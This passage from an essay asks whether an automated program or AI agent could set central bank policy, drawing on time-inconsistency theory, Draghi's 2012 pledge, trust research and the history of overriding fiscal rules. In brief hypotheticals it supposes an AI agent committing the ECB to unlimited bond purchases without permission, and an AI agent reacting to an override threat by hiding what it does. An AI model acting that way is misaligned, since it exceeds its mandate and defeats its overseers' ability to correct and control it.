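Donahue (2025) gives a different reason to value human rule in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*. He argues that the most popular objections to rule by those who know best do not apply to an AI that decides better than any human, but that a people ruled by one would lose the opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together. If a country decides after a long debate to accept somewhat higher inflation to keep more people in work, its citizens can take a shared pride in that decision that they could not take if Milton had made it for them.

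This is a good reason to keep the choice of w with the public, even if Milton would choose it better. It is a much weaker reason to keep people in charge of each interest rate decision, because a country can take credit for a result, such as a new bridge, even if a computer did the calculations.

#### Fair treatment

Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches its decisions, as distinct from the fairness of the results. Engel, citing the work of the American psychologist Tom Tyler, reports that whether people comply with almost any law depends most on how they feel officials or courts have treated them or someone close to them. A government could therefore lose public support by automating its decisions, even if the decisions improved.

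*Public Constitutional AI* applies this research to AI, arguing that people who feel a system has ignored their particular situation are less likely to accept its decision as legitimate. It also cites Tyler's finding that people see authorities as more legitimate when they advance the public's interests rather than their own. A machine has no career to protect, so people could see it as more legitimate in this respect, provided they do not suspect it of serving its owners.

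Tyler's research is about perceived legitimacy, so it cannot show that a machine lacks the right to decide. People can feel well treated by a government that has no right to rule them. Their feelings about a process can also change when the process does. Engel cites research by Henning and Langenbach in which giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer, which suggests that having a machine explain its decisions could restore some of the acceptance it would otherwise lose.

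The research also bears less on interest rates than on most government decisions. The FOMC does not hear individual cases, so replacing it with Milton would not deprive a builder facing bankruptcy of a hearing. Someone applying for a disability benefit could lose a hearing if a program made the decision. Even if the program calculated the benefit correctly, the applicant might feel that nobody had listened, and Tyler's evidence suggests that this feeling could make her less willing to obey the next decision, whoever makes it.

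## Credibility: whether a promise needs a person behind it

Credibility is the degree to which people expect policymakers to do what they have announced. When firms and workers believe a central bank's promise of 2% inflation, they set prices and wages to match, which makes the promise easier to keep. According to the best-known economic theory of credibility, a machine that follows a fixed rule is more credible than a person, because people who are free to choose are tempted to break their promises. This conflicts with the intuition that a promise carries weight only if a person stands behind it.

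### Why well-meaning officials break promises

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

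Budgets have the same problem. In the 1970s some politicians wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, and argued correctly that this could not affect investments the companies had already made. But as Kydland and Prescott point out, companies that expect such a tax invest less in finding new oil. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics describes the insight as covering tax rates as well as monetary policy.

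Until 1977 the case for rules had an obvious weakness, according to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*. If a rule led to good decisions, officials with discretion could make the same decisions. Friedman replied that officials know too little about the effects of their policies. Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even if officials know those effects exactly and everyone agrees on the goals. In their argument, choosing the best available option each time is enough to produce a bad result, and they stressed that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen.

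### What discretion costs

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the problem into a formula:

loss = (a/2) × inflation² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

The first part is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second part is the benefit of inflation that people didn't expect. As in the Lucas critique example, firms hire more when inflation is higher than expected. The government also gains, because inflation reduces the real value of its debt. In 1981 the United States had a public debt of about $1 trillion, so each extra percentage point of unexpected inflation saved it about $10 billion.

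Suppose people have already formed their expectations when the official chooses the inflation rate. One more point of inflation adds roughly a times the current rate to the harm and brings a benefit of b. The official therefore raises inflation until the added harm equals the benefit, at a rate of b/a. If a is 1 and b is 2, that rate is 2%.

Workers and firms can do this calculation too, so they expect 2% inflation from the start. The 2% inflation then surprises no one and creates no extra jobs. A binding rule would have given the country the same number of jobs with zero inflation.

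| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding rule keeps inflation at zero | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| An official breaks a promise that people believed | 0% | 2% | −2 |
| An official has discretion and people know it | 2% | 2% | 2 |
| An official delivers zero inflation that nobody expected | 2% | 0% | 4 |

Officials are tempted to break a promise that people believe, because doing so gives the best result. The bottom row shows why good intentions are not enough. An official who decides to be strict when people expect 2% inflation causes a recession, because firms have already agreed to wages they can now hardly afford.

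Zero stands here for whatever inflation rate is best. If the best rate is 2%, as most central banks now assume, discretion in this example would lead to 4% inflation.

### Which machines would solve the problem

Friedman's computer would solve this problem if nobody could interfere with it, because it would add the same percentage to the money supply whatever people expected. An optimising program might not solve it. If the program took people's expectations as given before each meeting and picked the interest rate with the lowest loss, it would arrive at b/a, as the official did. Kydland and Prescott were attacking this method, which engineers call optimal control and which many economists then wanted to use for planning policy.

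An AI agent that made each decision afresh would have the same problem. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) describes discretion as a rule that "provides no guarantees about the government's future behavior", which also fairly describes an agent whose mandate is written in ordinary words. Time inconsistency is therefore an argument for binding policy in advance, and it supports using Milton only if Milton's designers commit it to a policy beforehand.

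They could do so by setting b to zero, so that the program would gain nothing from surprises. A government can try something similar by appointing a governor who is known to hate inflation, but it has to guess the governor's b, whereas a program's b is written down.

### Reputation as a substitute for a rule

Officials who break a promise this year may find that nobody believes them next year. Barro and Gordon showed that this threat can do some of the work of a binding rule. In their model, an official who cheats faces a year in which people expect the discretionary inflation rate, after which trust returns. The lowest inflation rate that the threat can enforce is the one at which the gain from cheating equals the loss that follows:

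lowest enforceable inflation = (b/a) × (1 − q) ÷ (1 + q)

Here q is the weight the official gives to next year's loss compared with this year's. With a = 1 and b = 2, an official whose q is 0.9 can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.1%, which is almost as good as the rule. If q is 0.5, perhaps because the official expects to leave office soon, the lowest credible promise is about 0.7%.

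The record of central banks suggests that reputation can work well. They kept inflation low for most of the three decades before the pandemic, although no formula bound them. In *Trust in central banks*, Ehrmann notes that they also brought inflation down much more easily in the early 2020s than in the 1970s and 1980s, which he attributes partly to greater trust. He quotes Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, who defined credibility as being believed "even though you are bound by no rule". When Blinder asked central bank governors how to build credibility, their top-ranked answer was a history of keeping one's word.

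The theory gives good reason to prefer a binding rule to an official with no reputation to protect, but the rule has a much smaller advantage over a patient institution that people already believe.

### Policy made of words

A central bank can change market interest rates by talking. Suppose its rate is 4% and investors expect it to stay there, so a two-year loan costs about 4% a year. If the bank convinces them that it will cut the rate to 2% after one year, the cost of the loan immediately falls to about 3%.

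The anthropologist Douglas Holmes, who did fieldwork in central banks, argued in *Economy of Words* that central bankers' statements help bring about the economic conditions they describe, because people act on what the bankers say. On this view, a committee's speeches and press conferences are a large part of its policy, and replacing the committee with a formula would remove them.

A good formula would make some of that speech unnecessary. Investors who knew the central bank would follow the Taylor rule could work out future interest rates from their own forecasts of inflation and output. But they could not predict what would happen in a situation the formula did not cover, and the most famous statement by a central banker was made in such a situation.

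### "Whatever it takes"

In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy might default on their debts or leave the euro. They demanded higher interest on the two countries' bonds, which made the debts harder to repay and increased the fear. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, later described this in the bank's *Interview with Financial Times* (2012) as a "bad equilibrium", a situation in which people's expectations are self-fulfilling.

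On 26 July 2012, Draghi told an investment conference in London that the ECB was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", within its mandate. "And believe me, it will be enough," he added, according to the transcript, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference* (2012). The yield on Spain's ten-year bonds, roughly the interest rate Spain would pay to borrow for ten years, had reached a record 7.6%. BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012) reported that day that it fell to 7% after the speech.

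On 2 August Draghi said the ECB might buy government bonds, and on 6 September the bank published its plan, called Outright Monetary Transactions. The plan set no advance limit on purchases, but a country had to accept conditions on its economic policies before the ECB would buy its bonds.

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, measured how bond yields changed on the day of each announcement and the day after, allowing for 151 kinds of economic news that might also have moved them. Together, the three announcements lowered two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about 2 percentage points and ten-year yields by about 1 point. Yields in Germany and France hardly changed. The falls persisted over a five-day window. Two years later, the ECB had still bought no bonds under the plan, because no country had asked to use it.

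#### The man or the institution

Fortune (2019) called the speech "not even an institutional act but an individual one". There is good evidence that it was individual. According to Reuters' *Inside Mario Draghi's euro rescue plan*, neither Draghi's aides nor his colleagues on the Governing Council knew he would make such a sweeping promise. In interview transcripts included in Proto Thema's *When Europeans wanted to impose an Old Testament styled justice on Greece* (2014), Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, remembered the words as "totally impromptu". Draghi told the Financial Times that he had not cleared the speech with any government, but that the council had been thinking hard about the problem for months. He may have improvised the wording of something he had long been considering.

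But investors had other reasons to believe him. The ECB can create euros, so it can always pay for bonds priced in euros, and nobody else in the room could have made that promise. Draghi also had political support. The next day Angela Merkel and François Hollande, the leaders of Germany and France, said they were "determined to do everything to protect the eurozone", according to DW's *Protect and survive in Euroland* (2012). By 30 July Italy had endorsed his approach too, according to Treasury & Risk's *Draghi Takes the Offensive* (2012), which said he now had to deliver or face another sell-off.

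Some newspapers reported disappointment in the markets when the press conference of 2 August brought no immediate action, according to a press review by the think tank Bruegel. Draghi was the speaker both then and a week earlier, so his personal authority was evidently not enough. He spent the following weeks winning support, and by September he had the backing of Merkel and of every member of the Governing Council except Jens Weidmann, the head of the Bundesbank.

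The institution alone had not been enough either. The ECB had already bought limited amounts of troubled countries' bonds under an earlier programme, and Draghi said there was a sense that it had "run out of steam". *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* covers both programmes together and finds that yields in Italy, Spain and Portugal fell considerably. Lower risk of default explains 37% of the fall, and lower risk of a country leaving the euro 13%. The remaining 50% came from repairing markets that had become cut off from ordinary buyers. These figures include the earlier purchases, so they cannot show how much one speech lowered yields, but they suggest that investors cared about more than whether the euro would survive.

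#### The same sentence from a program

Suppose a program had the legal power to buy unlimited bonds for the ECB, and published Draghi's sentence on its own initiative. If Merkel and Hollande had endorsed it the next day, yields would probably have fallen, because investors would have had most of the same reasons to believe the promise. They would have known that the money existed and that the two most powerful governments in the euro area agreed.

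Draghi spoke before he had this support, which an AI agent would find harder to reproduce. By staking his reputation, he made it damaging for his colleagues and for governments to disown him, and then he had to persuade them in private. If an AI agent committed the ECB to unlimited purchases without permission, its owners would probably treat this as a malfunction and shut it down. Investors would expect that and put little trust in the promise.

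This is an advantage of having a person in charge. Draghi promised something he could not yet guarantee, on behalf of people he had not asked. Even though it turned out well, anyone who thinks unelected officials should consult elected politicians before taking such steps has reason to be uneasy about it.

If lawmakers had written a rule years earlier requiring the ECB to buy bonds when yields rose too high, investors might never have panicked. But governments that could count on a rescue would have had less reason to control their borrowing, which is the same problem as in the flood plain example. Draghi gave this danger as one reason for attaching conditions to the plan.

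### What people trust when they trust a central bank

The public's trust in a central bank matters too, although most people don't follow the bank's statements as closely as investors do. Ehrmann describes research finding that Dutch consumers who trusted the ECB expected inflation to be closer to the bank's target and were less uncertain about it. In Barro and Gordon's terms, trust keeps expected inflation down.

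Eickmeier and Petersen (2024) surveyed 4,151 German households for *Toward a Holistic Approach to Central Bank Trust* to find out what trust in the ECB rests on. Respondents rated their trust in the ECB from 0 to 10, and the average was 5.2, compared with 4.1 for political institutions in general. They also rated how much various factors mattered to their trust. Some factors concerned competence, such as the ECB's past success in keeping prices stable. Others concerned values, such as the integrity of its leaders, honest communication and concern for the public's well-being.

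For each answer, the table shows how much trust in the ECB differs between households that are one standard deviation apart, which is a typical gap.

| Answer | Difference in trust in the ECB, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| More trust in political institutions | +1.2 |
| Past price stability matters more | +0.4 |
| Decisions based on rules, evidence and facts matter more | +0.3 |
| More trust in other people | +0.14 |
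| Values matter more | −0.07 to −0.18 |

Basing decisions on fixed rules, technical analysis and evidence comes close to describing Milton. People who care about this trust the ECB more than others do, so a machine would appeal most to those who are already fairly satisfied. People who care about integrity and honesty trust the ECB less. They may think that central bankers lack these qualities. If so, replacing the bankers with a program could be an improvement, but these people may instead want a better person in charge. The survey cannot settle this because it measured what mattered to people, not how well they thought the ECB did on it.

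Trust in political institutions had by far the strongest link, three times as strong as that of past price stability. This is only a correlation, and a generally trusting person may give high scores to everything. (The link with trust in other people nearly quadruples if the researchers leave out political trust.) Even so, it suggests that Germans judge the ECB partly as another arm of government. They would probably judge a program that a government had installed the same way, whatever they thought of AI.

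#### Whether a good record would win people over

Years of stable prices might do little to build trust in Milton. In a randomised trial, Hayo showed Germans a graph of the ECB's inflation target and actual inflation from 1999 to 2017. On average, seeing the graph made no significant difference to their trust. Trust rose only among people who preferred no political party, and the inflation record seems to have influenced them more than the target did.

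Trust in a central bank also depends on things it cannot fully control. Ehrmann cites a study of roughly the ECB's first decade, in which economic growth and unemployment affected trust but missing the inflation target did not, after accounting for the rest of the economy. Inflation stayed fairly close to the target in those years, and people do notice larger misses. In the early 2000s, the share of Britons satisfied with the Bank of England exceeded the share dissatisfied by 40 to 50 percentage points. By the third quarter of 2023, after a surge in inflation, the dissatisfied share was larger by 20 points. Ehrmann concludes that central banks lose trust quickly and regain it slowly.

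*Central bank communication and trust* (Mochhoury, 2023) reports another randomised trial, in which simpler messages with relatable content raised trust in the ECB. A language model could easily write such messages. But Ehrmann also reports research in which communication worked better when the speaker shared the listener's gender, race or nationality. If people respond to those similarities, a machine may be at a disadvantage unless its owners give it a voice and a face to suit each listener, which could backfire with people who value honesty.

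Two recent trials could tell us more, but no results have been posted for either. In *Interpersonal trust, trust in central banks and central bank communication*, Dovern (2025) planned to give about 3,000 German households different facts about the ECB, including its target and its inflation record, to learn whether people who distrust others respond differently. If they ignore a good record, Milton's would not persuade them either.

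In the other trial, described in *Central Bank Communication, Conversational AI, and Macroeconomic Expectations* (2026), Ash and colleagues planned to have a chatbot describe Fed chair Warsh to about 3,000 Americans. Some would hear that he was strict on inflation and others that he favoured lower interest rates, either in a single exchange or in a longer conversation. The researchers will then measure what people expect of interest rates and inflation, and how much they trust the Fed. But the trial doesn't test whether a promise needs a person behind it, because every participant hears from a chatbot about a human chair. To test that, researchers would have to attribute the same promise to a person for some participants and to a program for others.

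### Who can rewrite the program

A program that follows its rule perfectly can still lack credibility, because people also have to believe that nobody will change the rule. In the earlier example, with a = 1 and b = 2, suppose a program keeps inflation at zero, but people think there is a one in four chance that the government will rewrite it this year to produce 2% inflation. They will then expect inflation of 0.5% on average. If the government keeps its promise and leaves the program alone, inflation is zero, which is lower than people expected, so the country loses jobs and the formula gives a loss of 1.

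Kydland and Prescott saw that a rule needs protection from the people who made it. They wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure, and institutions that made changing them slow and difficult except in emergencies. They suggested, among other things, that Congress pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. The delay removes most of the temptation to change the rules for the sake of a surprise, since workers and firms would adjust their wages and prices before the change arrived.

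A law putting Milton in charge of interest rates would normally be no more secure than the Fed's current independence, because Congress could undo either with an ordinary vote. The ECB's independence is better protected because it rests on a treaty that the member states can amend only unanimously. A program written into that treaty would be very hard to change, even to correct a fault.

The central bank's staff could change the interest rate without editing the code. If Milton used the Taylor rule, raising the estimate of the output gap by 2 percentage points would raise the rate by 1 point. Nobody can observe the output gap, so it would be hard to prove that a small revision before an election was dishonest. A rule with fewer estimates, such as Friedman's, leaves less room for such manipulation.

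If an AI agent set interest rates, keeping the promise would also depend on the company that built the model, which might update it, withdraw it or train its successor to weigh inflation differently. Outsiders would have trouble telling a repair from a change of policy. The central bank could keep its own copy and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It could also make each new version wait two years before taking effect, as Kydland and Prescott proposed for laws, while outsiders compared its decisions with those of the old one. These steps would limit what the supplier could do in secret, but the government could still order the bank to install different software.

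Ehrmann cites a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s that found about 10% faced political pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen policy. Other research in Ehrmann's survey found that national politicians were more likely to press the ECB for looser policy when public trust in it was low. Politicians would have the same motive to press whoever maintained Milton.

In May 1974 Helmut Schmidt, soon to become West Germany's chancellor, wrote in a confidential report that his party could gain nothing from a public fight with the Bundesbank because "public opinion would not stand on our side." No law prevented the party from starting such a fight. A chancellor who wanted to loosen Milton's formula would have to make the same calculation, and the formula would be safe only if enough voters were prepared to defend it.

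## Override: keeping the power to stop an automatic policy

Making Milton's formula impossible to loosen would prevent a chancellor from abusing it before an election, but it would also prevent anyone from stopping it in a disaster. Someone might be content for a machine to set interest rates on ordinary days and still want people to have an override, the power to suspend or change what an automatic mechanism would do. This is a smaller demand than having people choose every rate, and governments have much more experience with it.

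An override can be planned or unplanned. A planned override uses an escape clause, a part of the rule written in advance that specifies when someone may suspend the rule, who decides and sometimes for how long. For example, a law could require the Fed to follow the Taylor rule except during a banking panic. If Congress instead passed a new law in the middle of a panic telling the Fed to ignore the formula, the override would be unplanned. The difference matters for credibility because people can take an escape clause into account when they decide whether to believe a promise.

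### What it should cost to suspend a rule

The power to suspend a rule is useful in a disaster, but it makes the rule less believable the rest of the time. In the earlier example of time inconsistency, officials gained 2 points on the loss formula by breaking a promise that people believed. If they can suspend the rule whenever they like, people expect them to do so, and the country ends up with a loss of 2 every year.

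Suppose also that a disaster happens one year in twenty, and that following the rule during the disaster causes a loss of 30. The result depends on how much suspending the rule hurts officials, perhaps through embarrassment or lost votes.

| Cost of an override | Loss in an ordinary year | Loss in a disaster year | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
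| So high that nobody would pay it | 0 | 30 | 1.5 |

With an override cost of 5, officials leave the rule alone in ordinary years, because overriding it would gain them only 2. In a disaster they override it, because doing so avoids a loss of 30. Any cost between 2 and 30 would have this effect, but the designers have to guess these numbers. If overriding the rule were worth 6 in an election year, a cost of 5 would not prevent it.

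*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) applies this idea to people. A government appoints a conservative central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers average inflation, but the central banker does too little for output and jobs when the economy suffers a shock. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the central banker, though using it would also hurt the government. Dismissal is worthwhile only after an extreme shock, so the central banker can ignore the threat after a small shock but gives way and supports the economy after an extreme one.

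In this model, the government only needs to threaten an override. A fixed formula cannot respond to a threat, so someone would have to suspend it and accept the consequences. An AI agent might respond, but perhaps by hiding what it was doing instead of setting a better interest rate.

There is also a limit to how hard governments will agree to make an override. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, point out that a stronger commitment is harder to break, and that this is a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments. A government that could override Milton only by amending the constitution might never adopt it.

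### Gold in wartime

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price, which automatically limited the quantity of money. If a central bank issued too many notes, people exchanged them for gold, and the bank had to reduce the number of notes before its gold ran out.

Bordo and Kydland (1990) argue in *The gold standard as a rule* that before 1914 Britain, and to a lesser extent the United States, treated the promise to exchange notes for gold at a fixed price as a rule with an escape clause. A government could suspend the exchange during a war, provided it later restored the old price. According to Bordo's account in the NBER's *Monetary Policy Regimes, the Gold Standard, and the Great Depression*, the government printed money and sold debt to pay for the war, and lenders understood that it would eventually repay them in gold or in paper money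 that had kept its value. After the war, it adopted deflationary policies to return to gold.

Britain suspended payments in gold in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed them at the old price in 1821. The United States suspended them during the Civil War and resumed in 1879. Both governments got the emergency money they wanted and eventually kept their promise to pay in gold.

Returning to gold was the hard part, because by the end of a war the government has already spent the borrowed money, and pushing prices back down hurts businesses and workers. *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable* calls a refusal to return a second default, which would be unjustified and would destroy the government's reputation. The paper looks for conditions under which a government would return anyway. Britain returned again in 1925, at the pre-war price, and had several years of high unemployment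 before abandoning gold in 1931.

Wars suit an escape clause because everyone can see when they begin and end, and few governments would start one just to be allowed to print money. An economic slowdown is much easier to exaggerate. The clause also depended on a government's reputation. Bordo and Kydland found that other countries often treated the gold standard more as a desirable goal, so the same clause probably would not have worked everywhere.

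### Automatic cuts in the American budget

In December 1985, Congress tried to eliminate the federal deficit with a law known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, after its sponsors. It set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the expected deficit was too far above the maximum, the law required cuts across most of the budget, half from defence and half from other programs.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) describes how the cuts worked. The president's budget office and Congress's budget office estimated the deficit and calculated a cut for each program. They sent their figures to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's auditing agency, who reviewed them and reported the final amounts. The president then had to order exactly those cuts. Congress had a short period to avoid them by passing its own savings.

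Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the law, sued within hours of its signing. A union of government employees sued too, because the law had suspended its retired members' cost-of-living increases. The case depended on the Comptroller General's role in carrying out the cuts. Congress could remove him from office, and the Constitution does not let Congress control an official who carries out the law.

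The law's defenders replied that the Comptroller General's work was essentially mechanical. The Court disagreed, because someone had to judge the facts, interpret the law and decide which calculations it required. Congress had designed the process to be automatic, but it still involved enough discretion that it mattered who was in charge. The Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in July 1986.

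The law had a backup procedure for this situation. The two offices' report would go to a committee of Congress, and both houses would have to pass the cuts and the president would have to sign them. Congress could now prevent cuts by not passing them, which was the problem the law was meant to solve. In 1987 Congress gave the job of determining the cuts to the president's budget office, but it also postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. It dropped the fixed targets in 1990. The deficit for 1991, which the original law had set at zero, was about $269 billion.

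*Bowsher v. Synar* would also affect who could override an American Milton. The Court cited an earlier ruling that one house of Congress could not cancel a decision Congress had delegated to an official. By the same reasoning, Congress probably could not give one of its committees a switch to stop Milton. It would have to pass a new law each time it wanted to stop Milton, which the president could veto, or give the switch to someone it did not control.

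### Doctors' fees and the growing cut

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, pays doctors according to a list of fees. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate to control the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (2014), the formula compared total spending over the years with a cumulative target. It raised fees faster when spending was below the target and reduced later fees to recover the difference when spending was above it.

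Medicare's fees for doctors fell in 2002, and doctors protested. From 2003 on, Congress replaced every scheduled cut with something milder. In *What was the Medicare 'doc fix' legislation?*, Norris (2020) counts 17 such laws between 2003 and 2014. The policy had no escape clause, so Congress had to pass a new law each time it wanted to override a cut.

Because the target accumulated, each time Congress postponed a cut, the next one grew, which made another override more likely. Suppose the target is $100 billion a year and spending is $104 billion. After one year, the government has to recover $4 billion. After five years, it has to recover $20 billion. To do that in a single year, it would have to cut spending to $80 billion, a reduction of 23%. The real formula was more complicated, but postponed cuts added up in the same way. By early 2015, doctors faced a 21.2% cut that April, according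 to Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment reform and the SGR*.

On 16 April 2015, President Obama signed a law repealing the formula (Congressional Research Service, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015*, 2015).

The formula may still have reduced the deficit. House Ways and Means Committee Democrats wrote in *Repealing and Replacing the SGR* (2015) that Congress had spent nearly $170 billion postponing the cuts. But the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB, 2015), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, calculated that Congress had paid for 98% of the postponements since 2004 with savings elsewhere, and credited the formula with $165 billion of deficit reduction.

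These figures are compatible. If Congress spent about $170 billion more on doctors than the formula allowed and saved nearly as much elsewhere, the deficit was much lower than if it had raised the fees without those savings. CRFB admitted that some of the savings were gimmicks and that many would come only years later. It also said the formula had clearly failed as a way to set doctors' pay. Still, legislators usually offset the cost of overriding it.

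### Sweden's pension brake

Sweden's parliament completed a new pension system in May 2001 by adopting an automatic balancing mechanism, according to Settergren, one of its designers. The system credits workers' contributions to individual accounts but spends most of the money on current pensions. *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism* explains that the accounts earn interest equal to the growth of average earnings. The mechanism, often called the brake, lowers that interest rate if the system is heading for a deficit.

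The brake depends on one number:

balance ratio = (value of future contributions + reserve funds) ÷ pensions promised so far

The brake starts when the balance ratio falls below 1 (Center for Retirement Research, 2009), and it also applies to people who have already retired. In a simplified example, if earnings grow by 2% and the balance ratio is 0.97, pensions are multiplied by 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.99, so pensioners get about 1% less money than the year before.

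The ratio first fell below 1 in 2008, when the financial crisis reduced the value of the reserve funds. Because of delays in the calculation, the brake was due to affect pensions in 2010. The required cut was so large that the government changed the mechanism to soften its first effects, according to the Center for Retirement Research (2011). The government replaced the funds' year-end value with a three-year average, which made later cuts larger.

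Sweden slowed the automatic adjustment to pensions but, unlike Congress with the Medicare formula, let it happen. In 2010 pensions fell in money terms for the first time. The government also cut pensioners' taxes, but many still felt the reduction, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report and Sweden's Pensions in 2008* (2010).

The mechanism also had an effect that few voters would have noticed in advance. Once the system recovers, pensions and accounts temporarily grow faster than usual to catch up. The Center for Retirement Research gives the example of a worker who has 1,000 kronor in an account and adds 100 a year. The account earns 4% for two years under the brake and then 6% for two years, so the original 1,000 kronor ends up almost exactly where it would have been at a normal rate of 5%. But money the worker adds after the brake starts misses some of the low interest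 and gets all of the high interest, so the worker comes out slightly ahead. A pensioner never gets back the money lost during the two years of lower payments. Pensioners could reasonably want someone to be able to change a formula once people see that it is unfair.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany has the most elaborate override among these cases, and courts and politicians have tested it hard. Its constitution contains a debt brake, which until 2025 limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of the country's annual output. The structural deficit leaves out the effects of booms and slumps, so the government can borrow more in a slump and less in a boom. The states (Länder) could not run a structural deficit at all.

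The brake's escape clause lets the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, vote to exceed the limit in a natural catastrophe or an unusual emergency that is beyond the government's control and seriously harms its finances. The Bundestag used the clause during the pandemic, and in April 2021 it allowed €60 billion of extra borrowing, which turned out not to be needed. In early 2022 a new government moved the €60 billion into a climate fund for use in later years and counted it as 2021 debt.

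Members of the opposition sued, and in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer. The court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023) lists three reasons, each of which was enough by itself. Parliament had not shown how the climate spending would help to overcome the pandemic. An emergency declared for one year could not justify borrowing in later years. Parliament had also passed the supplementary budget after the year it covered had ended.

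The court left the Bundestag wide discretion over how to respond to an emergency, but held that this discretion narrows as the emergency recedes. The longer legislators keep using the clause, the more detailed their reasons must be. This makes a long suspension harder to justify than a short one, without making it harder to act in the first week of a disaster.

The climate fund immediately lost €60 billion, and the government declared an emergency for 2023 as well. In *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023*, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, argued for returning to the debt brake because moderate debt leaves room to borrow in the next crisis. A year later, the governing coalition collapsed in a dispute over whether to suspend the brake again.

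In March 2025, Germany changed the debt brake itself. Dullien (2026) notes in *Reform der Schuldenbremse* that the outgoing Bundestag passed the reform after the country had elected a new one. Defence spending above 1% of output no longer counts towards the borrowing limit. A separate fund can borrow €500 billion for infrastructure and climate protection over 12 years, and the Länder together may now borrow 0.35% of output. The emergency clause and the adjustment for booms and slumps remain.

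The Bundesbank's *Wie die Schuldenbremse weiterentwickelt werden könnte* (2025) estimates that government debt would have fallen well below 60% of annual output under the old limits, but could approach 90% by 2040 under the new ones and later pass 100%. The Bundesbank regards heavy borrowing for defence and infrastructure as understandable for a time, but the defence exemption has no limit and no end date. It proposes raising the threshold above which defence spending is exempt by half a percentage point a year, from 1.5% of output in 2030 to 4% in 2035, and then abolishing the exemption. This would resemble the gold standard's escape clause, under which a government promised from the start to return to the rule.

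There is still no agreement on how to return. In June 2026 a government commission considered setting a new deficit limit each year with a formula based on debt, economic growth and targets for reducing debt, according to *Expertenkommission erwägt atmende Schuldenbremse*. The following month, the commission's 15 members split into three camps. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Reform der Schuldenbremse* reports that the Christian Democrats' side wanted to keep the 0.35% limits while debt is above 60% of output and end the defence exemption by 2035. The Social Democrats' side wanted to end the exemption by 2040 and also allow borrowing of 0.8% of output a year for investment.

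The economists Philippa Sigl-Glöckner and Isabella Weber proposed following the European Union's debt rules and making full employment an equal goal in the constitution, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Blatt*. Their proposal would still require judgment, because someone would have to weigh jobs against debt. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026) reports that the governing parties are divided too.

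Germany's federal budget for 2027 includes spending of almost €561 billion and new borrowing of almost €123 billion, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Schlussdebatte* (2026). With the special funds for infrastructure and the armed forces, new debt will exceed €210 billion, as Deutschlandfunk's *Staatsausgaben* (2026) reported when the Bundestag passed the budget in late November. Germany's annual output is roughly €4.5 trillion, so the old limit of 0.35% would have allowed about €16 billion before any adjustment for the slump. The brake still limits borrowing, though, and ministers had to close a gap of €34 billion to complete the budget.

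Changing the debt brake requires a two-thirds majority, and that requirement kept the rule largely intact for 15 years. But when the main parties decided that they needed to rearm, they assembled the majority within weeks of an election. The requirement may even have made the change bigger, because politicians who doubted that they could get such a majority again had reason to ask for everything at once.

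### Automatic policies that people accept

Most automatic policies, including unemployment insurance, don't cause this trouble. A progressive income tax is also automatic, because it takes a smaller share of someone's income when that income falls. Suppose the tax is 20% on income up to $50,000 and 40% above that. If someone's income falls by 17%, from $60,000 to $50,000, their tax falls by 29%, from $14,000 to $10,000, so their income after tax falls by only 13%.

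Indexing ties a benefit or a tax threshold to prices. If prices rise by 5%, an indexed pension of $1,000 a month becomes $1,050, which buys the same amount as before. In *Automatic Government* (1988), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver examined why American politicians indexed so many policies, even though doing so meant giving up the chance to vote for increases and take the credit.

These mechanisms move far more money than many of the rules that politicians override, which suggests that people object less to automation itself than to its effects on them at a bad time.

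| Mechanism | What it does when times are hard | What politicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Pays more people | Kept it, and often added to it in recessions |
| Progressive income tax | Takes less from people whose income falls | Kept it |
| Inflation indexing | Raises benefits along with prices | Mostly kept it |
| US deficit law | Cuts spending | Postponed the targets, then dropped them |
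| Medicare fee formula | Cuts doctors' fees | Postponed the cuts 17 times, then repealed it |
| Swedish pension balancing | Slows or reverses pension increases | Softened it, then let it work |
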